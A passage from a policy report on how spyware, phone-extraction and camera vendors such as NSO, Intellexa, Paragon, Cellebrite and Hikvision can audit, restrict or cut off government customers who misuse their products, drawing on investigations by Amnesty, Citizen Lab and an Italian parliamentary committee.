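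On 2 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, challenged NSO's second claim. He wrote on X that the "Israeli owner of the Pegasus system had full access" to what the previous government's services had collected with it. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reported that NSO had not answered requests for comment by the following day. Starks cited no document or log supporting the allegation. Tusk is not a neutral witness, since he says he was a target himself and accuses the former governing party of wiretapping the opposition. But Polish prosecutors, who charged nine people over the use of Pegasus that week, may be able to examine the customer's side of the system, which the American court never saw. Amnesty made a more limited comment on Tusk's statement, repeating that NSO runs the delivery servers and monitors customer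 systems, and saying that governments have to trust the company's assurances without an independent audit.

### Intellexa's training video

The evidence of vendor access is more direct for Intellexa's Predator. Three media organisations, Inside Story, Haaretz and WAV Research Collective, obtained internal Intellexa documents and videos, and Amnesty examined a selection. One video, from mid-2023, shows a training session for support staff. The instructor used TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial remote-control program, to open a system on a customer's premises. When a trainee asked whether this was a test, the instructor said it was a live "customer environment". The TeamViewer panel listed at least ten apparent customers by code name.

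For the next half hour, the staff looked through the customer's logs. The logs showed an apparently failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the target's internet address and the phone's software versions but not its number. Amnesty International saw no sign that the customer had approved the connection, though the customer may have agreed to such access in advance.

Amnesty could test in several ways whether the material was genuine. It had already linked two web domains visible in the video to Predator by tracking the spyware's servers. Company records showed that Intellexa had bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty had independently counted seven probable customers around September of that year. File names and settings in a leaked technical document also matched Predator samples that Citizen Lab had captured while investigating attacks on Egyptians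 in 2021.

The evidence is less complete on whether the vendor's staff could read stolen data, the question that matters most to victims. At one point in the video, the instructor switched windows and revealed a login page with a username already filled in. Amnesty identified it as the page for the dashboard where customers pick targets and read stolen data, and concluded that staff had privileged access to the most sensitive parts of the system. The network connection and saved username make that a reasonable inference, but Amnesty did not report seeing anyone log in or open a victim's photos or messages. It cautioned that the video does not establish such access for every customer or at all times.

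Haaretz asked Intellexa whether it had access to customers' systems, whether the customers had approved that access and what limits applied. A lawyer for Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, did not answer these questions but replied on 3 December 2025 that Dilian had "not committed any crime nor operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else". Less than three months later, according to Rijtano's *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (2026), a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other executives linked to Intellexa on charges that included illegal access to computer systems.

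Intellexa seems to have been able to see much of what it would have needed to guard against abuse. In the video, it used a real attack on someone as teaching material. Nothing in Amnesty's account suggests that it used what it could see to look for abuse.

### Paragon and the logs in Rome

Paragon says it cannot see how customers use its spyware. Its representatives told an Italian parliamentary committee in 2025 that the company did not know whom its customers targeted and could not see the data collected. WIRED's October 2026 profile, *The Secrets of the US Spyware King*, also reports that the company "has no technical way to know if customers misuse its software", or to disable customers who do (quoted in Sandvik, 2026, *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*).

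COPASIR, the committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, investigated the use of Paragon's spyware, Graphite, after WhatsApp sent warnings to Italian users. Its *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a spyware system keeps records. Each operator must log in with a username and password. A database stores what the spyware takes from the target, and a separate audit log records every operation and every access to the system, including visits by Paragon's technicians. Both are stored on the customer's servers. The customer can delete the data taken from the target but not the entries in the audit log.

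On 7 May 2025 committee members visited both intelligence agencies and searched the two records for the phone number of Francesco Cancellato, the news editor whom WhatsApp had warned. They found neither his number nor any request to put him under surveillance, and concluded that neither agency had used Graphite against him. This was a more serious check than any vendor is known to have made in the case, but it covered only two customers. COPASIR noted that Paragon did not bar foreign customers from targeting Italian numbers. Another government could therefore have attacked the editor's phone without leaving any trace in the Italian agencies' records.

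Even when the log confirmed that an agency had targeted someone, it could not show whether the target was legitimate, because the reason had to come from the agency. The agencies had put the two founders of the sea-rescue group under surveillance, although their contracts with Paragon forbade using the spyware against journalists and human rights activists. According to the explanation COPASIR reported, this did not breach the contracts because the agencies were interested in the men's possible role in irregular immigration, not their activism. Ethiopia had given Hacking Team a similar explanation.

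Paragon said it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it ended its contracts when they declined. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Italian intelligence did not consider an audit of the system logs acceptable. Paragon then referred questions about the journalists to the Italian government "as the sovereign authority of the country", according to LaPresse (2025). The offer qualifies the statement in WIRED. Paragon could not watch its customers, but it evidently believed that the logs would show whether its system had been used against Cancellato if the customer opened them. Paragon could not know about misuse partly because it had chosen to leave the logs with its customers.

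The evidence that emerged came from outside Paragon. WhatsApp's security team noticed suspicious activity in October 2024 and later counted 61 affected accounts in Europe, seven of them Italian. On 10 June 2025 Citizen Lab told Paragon that it had forensically confirmed attacks on several European journalists. The same iMessage account appeared on every phone Citizen Lab had analysed, which suggested that a single customer had targeted them all.

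COPASIR was uneasy about this kind of detection because a platform that warns its users may expose a lawful investigation. It urged the government and parliament to consider having an official body check whether an operation is legal before the platform notifies anyone. The concern is genuine, but under such a rule a state body could have delayed the warnings that revealed this case.

### Where to keep the record, and who may open it

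Logs on the customer's own servers, as in Graphite, are the easiest for intelligence services to accept, because no foreign company learns whom they are watching. Number-plate systems likewise keep logs of police searches. But the agency under suspicion decides who may see the logs. A log that nobody can erase also reduces privacy, because it lists the people a state has spied on, including those who turned out to be innocent. Italian law requires the agencies to destroy intercepted material, and COPASIR warned that modern spyware may store data they cannot delete without the supplier's help. That warning is hard to reconcile with COPASIR's earlier statement that customers can delete what they collect. A vendor could reduce the conflict between keeping logs and destroying intercepted material by storing the two separately, so that an agency can delete a target's messages but not the entry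 showing that it took them.

The system would encrypt each entry in a sealed log, and someone outside the customer agency would hold the key and use it only after a credible complaint. If the vendor held the key, intelligence services would object, with some justification, that a foreign company could learn their secrets. A judge or a parliamentary committee could hold it instead and disclose only whether a particular phone number appeared. COPASIR's search for Cancellato's number came close to this, although the agencies had to give the committee's members access. The arrangement would work less well in countries without independent courts, where it is needed most. It also depends on victims knowing they were targeted and guessing which government to complain about.

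Geographic limits don't require anyone to read a log. The software refuses a number or location outside the licence, and the vendor learns nothing about the case. Such limits, like those in NSO's Ghanaian contract, can protect exiles abroad but not critics at home. Police will object that traffickers and terrorists cross borders. A smaller drawback is that Pegasus has to locate a phone before it can apply the rule, which intrudes on the privacy even of targets it then rejects. The vendor can also remove the limits whenever it wants. Most Pegasus customers cannot target American or Israeli numbers, but Amnesty International found that this was a policy rather than a technical barrier, and that NSO could add countries to a licence.

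Live monitoring by the vendor offers the best chance of stopping an abuse while it is happening, but it also attracts the strongest objections. A second organisation could see the private life of everyone under surveillance, and Intellexa could not keep even its own training videos secret. Governments would fear that the vendor, or its home state, was following their investigations. The vendor might still fail to recognise an abuse, since Intellexa could not have worked out from the internet address and software version in the Kazakh log whether the target was a drug dealer or a reporter. A vendor that monitored its customers also could no longer defend itself by saying it had not known what they were doing.

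An automatic alert would be less intrusive. The customer's system could notify the vendor or an overseer when, for example, an agency selected a number on a protected list, without revealing anything taken from the phone. The list would be sensitive, and it would not protect journalists who never registered. But NSO's monitoring centre already receives alerts when someone may have detected an attack, so a similar alert about possible misuse seems technically feasible.

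## Investigating complaints and cutting customers off

Vendors rarely discover misuse themselves. In 2020 NSO opened 12 inquiries and preliminary reviews, all but one after a report from an outside whistleblower, the press or a campaign group, according to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021).

In these public cases, outsiders found the misuse, and no vendor is known to have reported it. Citizen Lab exposed Hacking Team's Ethiopian customer, and WhatsApp discovered the attacks it sued NSO over. In 2026 Citizen Lab found that someone had used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou, then a member of the European Parliament, while he sat on the committee investigating Pegasus. It also found spyware from another vendor, Candiru, on devices at Al Jazeera. Vendors may have caught other cases privately, but outsiders can't count them.

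NSO said in 2021 that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5 percent of customers' uses of Pegasus over three years. It was convinced that customers used its products properly "the vast majority of the time". The percentage is poor evidence for that, because people can complain only if they know they were targeted, and spyware is built to stay hidden. Polish prosecutors allege that the previous government used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022 (Smalley, 2026, *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware*). Some may have been legitimate suspects, but few could have complained at the time.

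### How NSO handles a complaint

Complaints from outside go to a confidential email account, which NSO's vice president for compliance reads. Compliance staff check whether the alleged attack was technically possible and whether they have enough information to investigate. Seven of the 12 reports in 2020 went no further, because they contained too little information or clearly had nothing to do with NSO's system. For the other five, NSO's management committee appointed a team led by a lawyer.

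The team asks the customer how it came to target the person, on what legal basis and for how long. The answers should be in logs on the customer's system, which NSO Group described as tamper-proof. NSO cannot retrieve the logs itself and can only suspend a customer that refuses to share them. A government that has misused the spyware may prefer suspension to a finding of abuse.

NSO described two of the 2020 inquiries without naming the countries. In one, its staff met senior officials of the customer agency several times, had a local law firm review the country's law, and concluded that the customer had kept to its terms. In the other, NSO staff reviewed a large amount of data and confirmed that the customer had targeted a "protected" individual. The board committee that also rules on risky sales then ended that customer's use of Pegasus. Because NSO published neither the allegations nor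 the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it was right to clear the first customer.

The people who decide complaints at NSO Group also have an interest in the outcome. The management committee approves sales and appoints the investigators, and by the end of 2023 its three members were the chief executive, the general counsel and the head of the division that deals with clients, according to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023). NSO took outside advice on the 2020 investigations. But if the committee upholds a complaint, the company loses a paying customer and the committee admits that it may have misjudged the sale.

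### The customers NSO says it dropped

In December 2019 NSO told The Jerusalem Post that it had cancelled contracts with three clients, at a loss of 250 million shekels. By June 2021 the total was five clients since 2016 and $100 million, or about 330 million shekels. If NSO calculated both losses the same way, it gave up two more customers and about 80 million shekels in those 18 months. Of the five investigations from 2020, one ended in a termination, two led to extra safeguards, and two were still open when NSO published its report.

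NSO reported that it suspended or terminated six customers in 2022 and 2023, and put the lost revenue at $57 million. For 2024, it disclosed three investigations and said it had dropped one customer. Its January 2026 report included no such count. These figures do not form an annual series because they cover different periods and mix suspensions with terminations.

In the 2023 report, NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, wrote that reports of misuse had fallen significantly, and credited the company's compliance work. That work may explain part of the decline, but NSO may also have had fewer customers after the United States blacklisted it in November 2021, or its customers may have become better at avoiding detection.

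Nobody outside NSO can confirm that any of these customers lost access, or why. NSO does not name them, and a government that never admitted buying Pegasus will not announce losing it. Outsiders cannot check the revenue figures either, since a contract with four years left costs far more to cancel than one about to expire. Danna Ingleton of Amnesty complained that the 2021 report "reads more like a sales brochure", and asked NSO to disclose its sales and contracts (Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”*).

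### An outside audit: AnyVision

A vendor can also have someone else investigate. In October 2019 NBC News reported that the Israeli military was using face recognition from the Israeli company AnyVision to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, had invested in AnyVision that summer, and AnyVision had agreed to follow Microsoft's principles on face recognition, which rule out surveillance that infringes democratic freedoms. Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to find out whether AnyVision had broken those principles.

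Microsoft and AnyVision announced the audit's findings in a joint statement in March 2020. The auditors confirmed that AnyVision's technology was in use at crossings between Israel and the West Bank. Based on the available evidence, they also found that it did not power a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank and never had. Microsoft decided to sell its stake anyway. It also stopped making minority investments in companies that sell face recognition, because a minority shareholder has too little control over how customers use the product.

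The audit was more independent than anything NSO has described, although a company with a stake in the answer chose the auditors, as the Chinese camera maker Hikvision did when it commissioned a review of its own conduct. The auditors rejected the allegation of mass surveillance, but that did not resolve every concern, because Palestinians at the crossings still had little choice about having their faces scanned. The audit also led to no customer being cut off. Microsoft instead ended its own connection to the company and gave up whatever influence it had.

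### Paragon and Italy

Paragon's break with Italy in 2025 is the best-documented case of a spyware vendor leaving a customer. It began with a tip to Citizen Lab in 2024 about a web domain. Citizen Lab used the security certificates on the domain's server to find other servers that it attributed to Paragon, and shared the results with Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Meta said the details were pivotal to its investigation. WhatsApp then found and blocked an attack that infected phones without the user tapping anything, and warned targeted users on 31 January 2025.

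Citizen Lab found traces of Graphite on the phones of the two sea-rescue founders. The traces on Giuseppe Caccia's phone were from seven dates, the first 22 December 2024 and the last the day WhatsApp sent the warnings. Those on Luca Casarini's phone were from 23 December. Citizen Lab found none on the phone of Francesco Cancellato, the news editor, but Android logs are patchy, so his phone may still have been infected. Apple had already warned David Yambio, a refugee advocate who worked with the two founders, in November 2024. Citizen Lab confirmed an attempt to infect his iPhone but could not at that stage link it to Paragon.

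The Italian government's account changed repeatedly. On 6 February it denied any knowledge of the affair. That night the Guardian reported that Paragon had cancelled its contract with two Italian customers after receiving unsatisfactory answers. On 12 February a minister told parliament that the government was a Paragon customer and that all its systems were still active. On 14 February the government said that it and Paragon had agreed to suspend the system during an investigation. On 19 February it told parliament that anything not yet disclosed was classified.

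In June, COPASIR reported that the agencies had suspended their use of Graphite and then ended the contracts after the press coverage. Paragon publicly disputed this, maintaining that it had ended the contracts itself because the check in Cancellato's case had been refused.

The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggested. The Guardian's report supports Paragon's claim that it acted early and on its own initiative, while the joint suspension supports the committee's version, at least for the following week. Neither side has published the letters that would settle who ended the contracts and when. Paragon's account also does not explain why it proposed a check only for the editor, when Citizen Lab had found the company's spyware on the phones of two activists whom its contracts were supposed to protect.

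The committee and Paragon also applied different tests. COPASIR found that the surveillance of Casarini, Caccia and Yambio was lawful. Rijtano reported in November 2026 that the activists dispute the justifications and say the agencies seriously violated their rights. Surveillance can comply with Italian law and still breach a contract that forbids targeting activists, and only Paragon could enforce that contract. Paragon never published a finding on whether the agencies had broken it. Sandvik, a security researcher, said Paragon had cancelled the two contracts rather than investigate.

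In Paragon's defence, it had no access to the logs and could hardly investigate a government that would not open them. It also lost two customers in a large European country by leaving, though this does not seem to have done lasting damage. Paragon and REDLattice, the American company with which its owner merged it, had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29 percent, and plan to list on Nasdaq, according to *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026). But once Paragon had left, it had no means of pressing the agencies for an answer, and Cancellato still had no answer from the company whose product WhatsApp believed someone had used against him.

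### Cellebrite's withdrawals

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces around the world tools for extracting data from phones. After public pressure or reports of abuse, it ended contracts in Bangladesh, Belarus, China, Hong Kong, Russia and Serbia, according to Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*.

Outsiders prompted the best-known of these decisions. In September 2020, Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, petitioned a Tel Aviv court over Cellebrite's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles many political prosecutions. Six months later, Cellebrite announced it was leaving Russia and Belarus. It left Bangladesh in 2021 after the digital rights group Access Now campaigned against its listing on Nasdaq. One of its customers in Bangladesh was the Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit accused of torture and extrajudicial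 killings.

Amnesty reported in December 2024 that Serbian police had used Cellebrite's tool to unlock the phone of Slaviša Milanov, an investigative journalist, and that someone had put spyware on it while the authorities held it. Cellebrite reviewed the allegations and announced in February 2025 that it had stopped the customers involved from using its products. Amnesty then documented another case, in which the authorities had used previously unknown flaws in Android to unlock a student protester's phone.

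Later complaints had less effect. KiprInform reported that Citizen Lab examined the phones of four Jordanian activists and other members of civil society whom the authorities had detained or questioned, and found evidence on every phone that data had been extracted with Cellebrite's tools. Citizen Lab also found that someone had used the tools on the phone of Boniface Mwangi, a Kenyan opposition politician, while police held it after his arrest in July 2025. Cellebrite did not answer Citizen Lab's questions about Kenya, and it replied about Jordan without answering the specific questions. As of June 2026, it did not appear to have cancelled contracts in either country.

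Cellebrite may have good reasons for treating these countries differently from Serbia, but it has not given them. Its "Ethics and Integrity Committee" reviews sales, but Citizen Lab noted that the company has never explained in detail how the committee reaches its decisions. Without an explanation, this treatment looks selective, because the forensic evidence from Jordan and Kenya was similar in kind to the evidence from Serbia.

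### Russia after the contract ended

On 31 May 2021, more than two months after Cellebrite announced its departure from Russia, Russian security officers took the activist Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg, and an investigator confiscated his iPhone 12. Citizen Lab found traces on the phone of a connection to Cellebrite equipment, dated 17 June, when the phone was still in official custody. The Russian interior ministry's expert report, which Pivovarov received during his prosecution, names the Cellebrite products and lists the search terms, which included opposition figures and his partner. In July 2022, a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

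The researchers obtained both pieces of evidence only because Russia released Pivovarov in a prisoner exchange in August 2024 and he had recovered his phone. He met them in Berlin in the autumn of 2025, and they published their findings in June 2026, five years after the extraction.

Cellebrite replied in a letter that any use in Russia after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized". The Record's *Russia used Cellebrite phone-hacking tool to crack down on dissident* quotes the letter, in which chief marketing officer David Gee added that the old hardware "would now be incompatible with modern devices". That is probably true in 2026, but it does not explain how the Russian experts got into an iPhone 12 in June 2021, when the model had been on sale for less than a year.

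Cellebrite also maintained that after March 2021 it could have stopped devices from working or receiving updates, according to SC Media's *Russia reportedly hacked dissident’s phone with Cellebrite tools after company cut ties* (2026). It is unclear why that did not happen in this case. Cellebrite's licence agreement allows it to disable the product remotely, but Citizen Lab pointed to earlier reporting that the function was missing or ineffective. The tool could run offline, and much of it kept working long after updates stopped.

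### What a cut-off stops

How quickly a vendor can cut a customer off depends mainly on what the product needs from the vendor. Pegasus works through NSO's servers, so if NSO shut down the servers a customer uses, that customer should be unable to infect new phones or receive more data from infected ones. A provider that runs the whole service on its own computers has even more control, as Microsoft showed in 2025 when it disabled services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

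Paragon says Graphite falls between the two extremes. It has no switch to disable a customer, but without essential updates the system "is rendered ineffective in about 12 hours", according to a company statement quoted by Sandvik. This is plausible because spyware depends on flaws that phone and app makers keep repairing, though repairs usually take much longer than 12 hours. Nobody has publicly tested the claim. The cancellation in Italy might have done so, but six days after the Guardian reported it, the minister said that every system was active. Either Paragon had not yet stopped the updates, or the minister was wrong, or the system lasted longer than Paragon says.

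Cellebrite's tool was at the other extreme, because a police force had the equipment on its own premises and could use it without contacting the company. Losing updates gradually makes such a tool less useful against new phones. But a confiscated phone stays on the software it had when police took it, so a tool that could open it in March can usually still open it in June.

Cellebrite now says it is moving all customers to subscriptions, and that devices will "immediately stop working" when a licence expires. If the expiry date is built into the device, this could work even offline, which would be an improvement. But a customer dropped in the second month of a one-year licence might still be able to use the tool for the remaining ten months, unless Cellebrite could also disable the device remotely. Shorter licences would reduce the problem, but police forces that have done nothing wrong would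 have to renew more often.

A technical cut-off also fails if the customer can buy the product from someone else. Authorities in Hong Kong reportedly kept getting Cellebrite technology and updates through resellers after the company stopped selling there. Sandvine, which makes network equipment, has also announced that it was leaving some countries, and it would have the same problem with any equipment it left behind. Russian investigators had other tools for breaking into phones besides Cellebrite's.

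Cutting a customer off does not recover the data it has already taken. NSO's standard contract lists deleting data as one possible remedy for a human rights violation, but leaves the deletion to the customer. Citizen Lab suspects that the Russian state may have used Pivovarov's phone to find further targets. One of the names in the search was Anastasiya Burakova, a lawyer. Hackers linked to Russia's security service later tried to attack her, though the researchers have not established a connection between the search and the attempted attack.

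Vendors have reasons to hesitate before they shut a system down. A police force accused of misuse may also be using the system to find a kidnapped child, and the accusation may be false. These are good reasons to suspend service only briefly while someone examines the logs, and to be able to suspend one unit without stopping the whole force. They do less to justify selling a product that the vendor cannot stop at all, because the vendor then couldn't cut off a customer even when the evidence was overwhelming.

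Citizen Lab has asked Cellebrite for a digital watermark as well as remote shutdown. The tool would leave a signed code, unique to each customer, on every phone it copied, and record the same code in a log that nobody could alter. A watermark would reveal much less to a suspect here than it would with spyware, because a suspect whose phone the police have confiscated already knows who has it. Police might still object that it would show how they had opened the phone. Pivovarov had to wait for a prisoner exchange and a chance meeting with specialists before he could prove what had happened to his phone. With a watermark, any competent examiner could have identified the customer as soon as Pivovarov's lawyer got the phone back in 2023.

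## Cameras, face recognition and number-plate readers

Unlike Cellebrite, which knew which police forces it had supplied, a camera maker often doesn't know who uses its products, because it sells in bulk to distributors and installers, who fit the same models in shops, prisons and police networks. The manufacturer may have no connection to a camera after it is installed. Companies that run number-plate readers as a cloud service, however, have a record of every search on their own computers, so they can hardly claim that they had no means of knowing how customers used the service.

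### Cameras sold through distributors

Even a customer's honest answer about purpose may not predict how it will use a product. *Caught on camera*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, describes how Tehran police published photographs of protesters outside the city's university and asked the public to identify them. The pictures came from what the government had called traffic cameras. A court later sentenced one of the students, Leila Hosseinzadeh, to 30 months in prison for "association and collusion against national security" and another 12 for propaganda. If a vendor had asked what the cameras were for, the government would have said traffic, which may have been true when Iran bought them.

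Outsiders struggle to trace cameras too. The campaign group Justice for Iran complained about Genetec, a Montreal company whose software manages video surveillance and number-plate recognition, alleging that distributors in Iran were selling its products. Genetec denied having any distributors there and said the companies named were misrepresenting themselves. The complaint went to Canada's National Contact Point, the government office that hears grievances under the OECD's guidelines for multinationals. The office had no means of investigating the facts and could neither confirm nor deny the allegation, according to OECD (2025). It examined only whether Genetec had a public human rights policy.

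Hikvision, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of security cameras. When campaigners asked about Myanmar, Hikvision (2023) replied that it had never sold directly to the authorities there and that its overseas customers were "usually distributors and integrators, not end-users". It also disclosed a contract clause that forbids distributors to resell to countries under US sanctions, or for use in weapons of mass destruction or "in support of serious human rights abuses". The clause binds the distributor but not the police force, which never signs it, and the distributor has no easy way of knowing what the police will do with a camera in five years' time.

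### Hikvision and Dahua in Xinjiang

Hikvision contracted directly with the police in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a mass scale, so distance from the end user cannot explain its business there. It bid for about 15 projects and won five, which the surveillance trade publication IPVM valued at about $293 million. Police files that became public in 2022 showed that its cameras were part of a programme for tracking and detaining Uyghurs, according to Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022).

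In January 2019, while the United States was considering sanctions, Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review the five contracts. The company published one sentence of his findings. Prosper had not found that Hikvision entered the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", knowingly committed abuses, or acted in wilful disregard. For years the company cited his appointment as evidence of good faith.

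More of the review came out in 2023, when IPVM obtained a recording of a talk Prosper had given to Hikvision's partners in Australia. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) reports that Prosper's team had received at least 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 of them line by line. The contract for Moyu, a mainly Uyghur county, worried him most. It identified Uyghurs as a group to focus on and called for surveillance of religious buildings. "We're not going to absolve the company," he recalled telling Hikvision. He did not think Hikvision was responsible, but said it had missed warning signs.

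The sentence Hikvision chose to publish is about intent. Under the Guiding Principles, it also matters whether a company looked for the risk, and Prosper's unpublished remarks on that point were much less favourable. Hikvision could have seen the problem at Moyu without knowing how the cameras were later used, because the warning was in the contract it signed.

Prosper also said that Hikvision built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government meant to use them, though Axios noted that he offered no evidence. IPVM argues that Hikvision must have known, because it operated the projects as well as building them. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series* also describes contracts under which Hikvision ran systems directly. If these accounts are right, Hikvision was closer to the engineers who run an operation for a ministry than to a manufacturer misled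 by its distributor.

Hikvision had also advertised cameras that could pick out ethnic minorities. When IPVM asked about a model that could automatically identify Uyghurs, the company removed the listing from its Chinese website without answering, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*. In 2020 Hikvision stated that its products no longer had this ability, but The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) disputed that. Dahua, Hikvision's main Chinese rival, has faced similar allegations and had five subsidiaries in Xinjiang in 2021. The neutral-tool defence does not work for ethnicity detection, because the vendor designed the feature to pick people out by ethnicity and a police force that uses it that way is not misusing the product.

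Both companies have since given up Xinjiang contracts. Dahua gave no reason, according to Security Today's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*. Hikvision left its five projects in December 2024. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* reports that the contracts dated from 2017 and were in long-term maintenance, and that observers presumed the company wanted to avoid further sanctions under the incoming Trump administration. Hikvision had already built the systems by then. Ending maintenance may make them decay sooner, but nobody has reported that the police took the cameras down.

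Investors had some influence over companies like these, though the most far-reaching decision came from a government. In June 2021 President Biden barred Americans from investing in Hikvision and other listed Chinese companies. The year before, a Swiss human rights group had filed a complaint against the bank UBS over its financial ties to Hikvision. Investors can also set conditions before they sell. After Amnesty reported on surveillance of Palestinians, ASN Impact Investors gave the Dutch camera maker TKH a year to adopt proper due diligence or lose the investment, according to Amnesty International (2024). Few of the government bans on Hikvision have included both a demand for changed conduct and a deadline.

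### Human rights listings and security bans

Governments have imposed some restrictions on Hikvision because of what its customers did in Xinjiang, and others because they fear that China, which controls the company, could use its cameras to spy on or disrupt the countries that install them.

| Date | Measure | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | US federal agencies may no longer buy Hikvision or Dahua equipment | National security |
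| October 2019 | US adds both companies to the Entity List, so American firms need a licence to supply them | Human rights |
| November 2022 | US communications regulator, the FCC, stops approving new models | National security |
| November 2022 | UK tells departments to stop installing cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law at sensitive sites | National security |
| March 2023 | US adds five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang to the Entity List | Human rights |
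| June 2025 | Canada orders Hikvision to close its Canadian business | National security |
| June 2026 | FCC extends its import ban to older models | National security |

The security case is open to dispute. Hikvision cites an October 2022 Atlantic Council report that found no empirical evidence of systematic coordination between the company and Beijing to steal personal data. It challenged the Canadian order in court, and in the United States it argued that the FCC cannot withdraw existing approvals on security grounds. The appeal judges seemed unpersuaded at a hearing in October 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. Since 13 October, the FCC has also barred devices that contain smart components made by companies on its security list (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). In the UK, ministers had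 promised to remove the cameras from sensitive sites by April 2025.

Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying cameras to the American market. The withdrawal is weak evidence that human rights pressure works on vendors. Hikvision had left its Xinjiang contracts two years earlier, but the American restrictions kept tightening because they were based on who controls the company. A vendor in that position has little commercial reason to vet its customers better. The Entity List measures are better targeted, especially those of 2023, which named the subsidiaries responsible for particular police projects. Hikvision left those projects 21 months later.

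### Milestone's licence clause

Milestone Systems, a Danish company, makes software that manages video from other manufacturers' cameras. It added a human rights clause to its end-user licence in 2009, before most spyware vendors had said anything about human rights. End users must accept the licence to run the software, so the clause applies to them, unlike Hikvision's, which applies only to distributors.

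An older version of Milestone's licence excluded any use connected with a violation of human rights under the Universal Declaration. The current *Milestone End-user License Agreement* (2025) extends this to any "adverse impact" on the rights of a person or group, and refers to regional charters such as the EU's. A breach causes the whole licence to "lapse immediately without notice", which makes further use unlawful. Milestone can also end a licence if its own investigators substantiate a complaint.

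This penalty is severe on paper, but the clause is so broad that it is hard to apply literally. For example, a shop whose camera looks into a neighbour's garden has probably had an adverse impact on someone's privacy. The clause also takes effect without anyone noticing. When a licence lapses, Milestone gains a legal claim, which it would bring in Copenhagen, but the agreement doesn't provide for a way to turn the software off. The agreement also gives the user "sole responsibility" for checking legality and states that Milestone has no independent access to the video. Milestone does receive some data when a customer activates a licence, including the number of devices and the server's internet address. It could use this data to check where its software is running, but not whom the customer is watching.

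Milestone has not publicly been known to end a licence under the clause, though it may have done so privately. But it began piloting human rights checks on customers in selected industries and countries only in 2024, 15 years after it wrote the clause. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company acknowledged that where it does not control the running system, it depends on assessments and reports from partners and customers.

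From 2015, French police used BriefCam, a video analysis program with face recognition that Milestone now sells. In November 2024 the French data protection authority formally ordered the interior ministry to bring its use of such software into line with privacy law, according to *French governmental bodies are under scrutiny by the Data Protection Authority* (Thiérache, 2025). Milestone's licence does not give the company the regulator's powers to inspect what the police are doing and give the ministry orders.

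### Axon's ethics board and the face-recognition pauses

Some American companies tried to prevent misuse by not selling the product at all. Axon, which makes Tasers and most of the body cameras American police wear, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In June 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because it considered the technology too unreliable, particularly for women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

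The board had less success in 2022. That spring a majority voted against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. In early June, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The members could not veto a product, so their strongest sanction was to resign publicly, which they could do only once.

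Axon's restraint on face recognition was also temporary. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as early research and said the technology had improved since 2019. Barry Friedman, who had chaired Axon's ethics board, objected that it was moving ahead without enough public debate or independent testing.

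IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all drew back from selling face recognition to the police within a few days in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Their promises differed:

- **IBM** stopped offering general-purpose face recognition altogether. In 2023 it nevertheless won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching, and argued that this was not the mass surveillance it had renounced.
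- **Amazon** announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition service, extended it indefinitely in May 2021 and is not known to have ended it. The pause covers face comparison only. A US government inventory published in early 2024 listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to analyse images.
- **Microsoft** said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it. Congress has not passed such a law. In 2024 Microsoft applied a similar ban to police use of OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

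Refusing to serve a whole class of customer is easy to administer, because the company does not have to judge individual police forces. Because these are cloud services, it can also close an account. The pauses probably had little effect on how much face recognition the police used, since specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia went on selling it. The pauses also cost the three companies little, because none of them was a leading supplier to the police.

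### Flock's shared network

Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, sells number-plate readers that record passing cars in a searchable database. A police department can let other departments search its cameras, and much of the product's value comes from this sharing. But it also means that an agency hundreds of miles from the city that pays for the cameras can misuse them.

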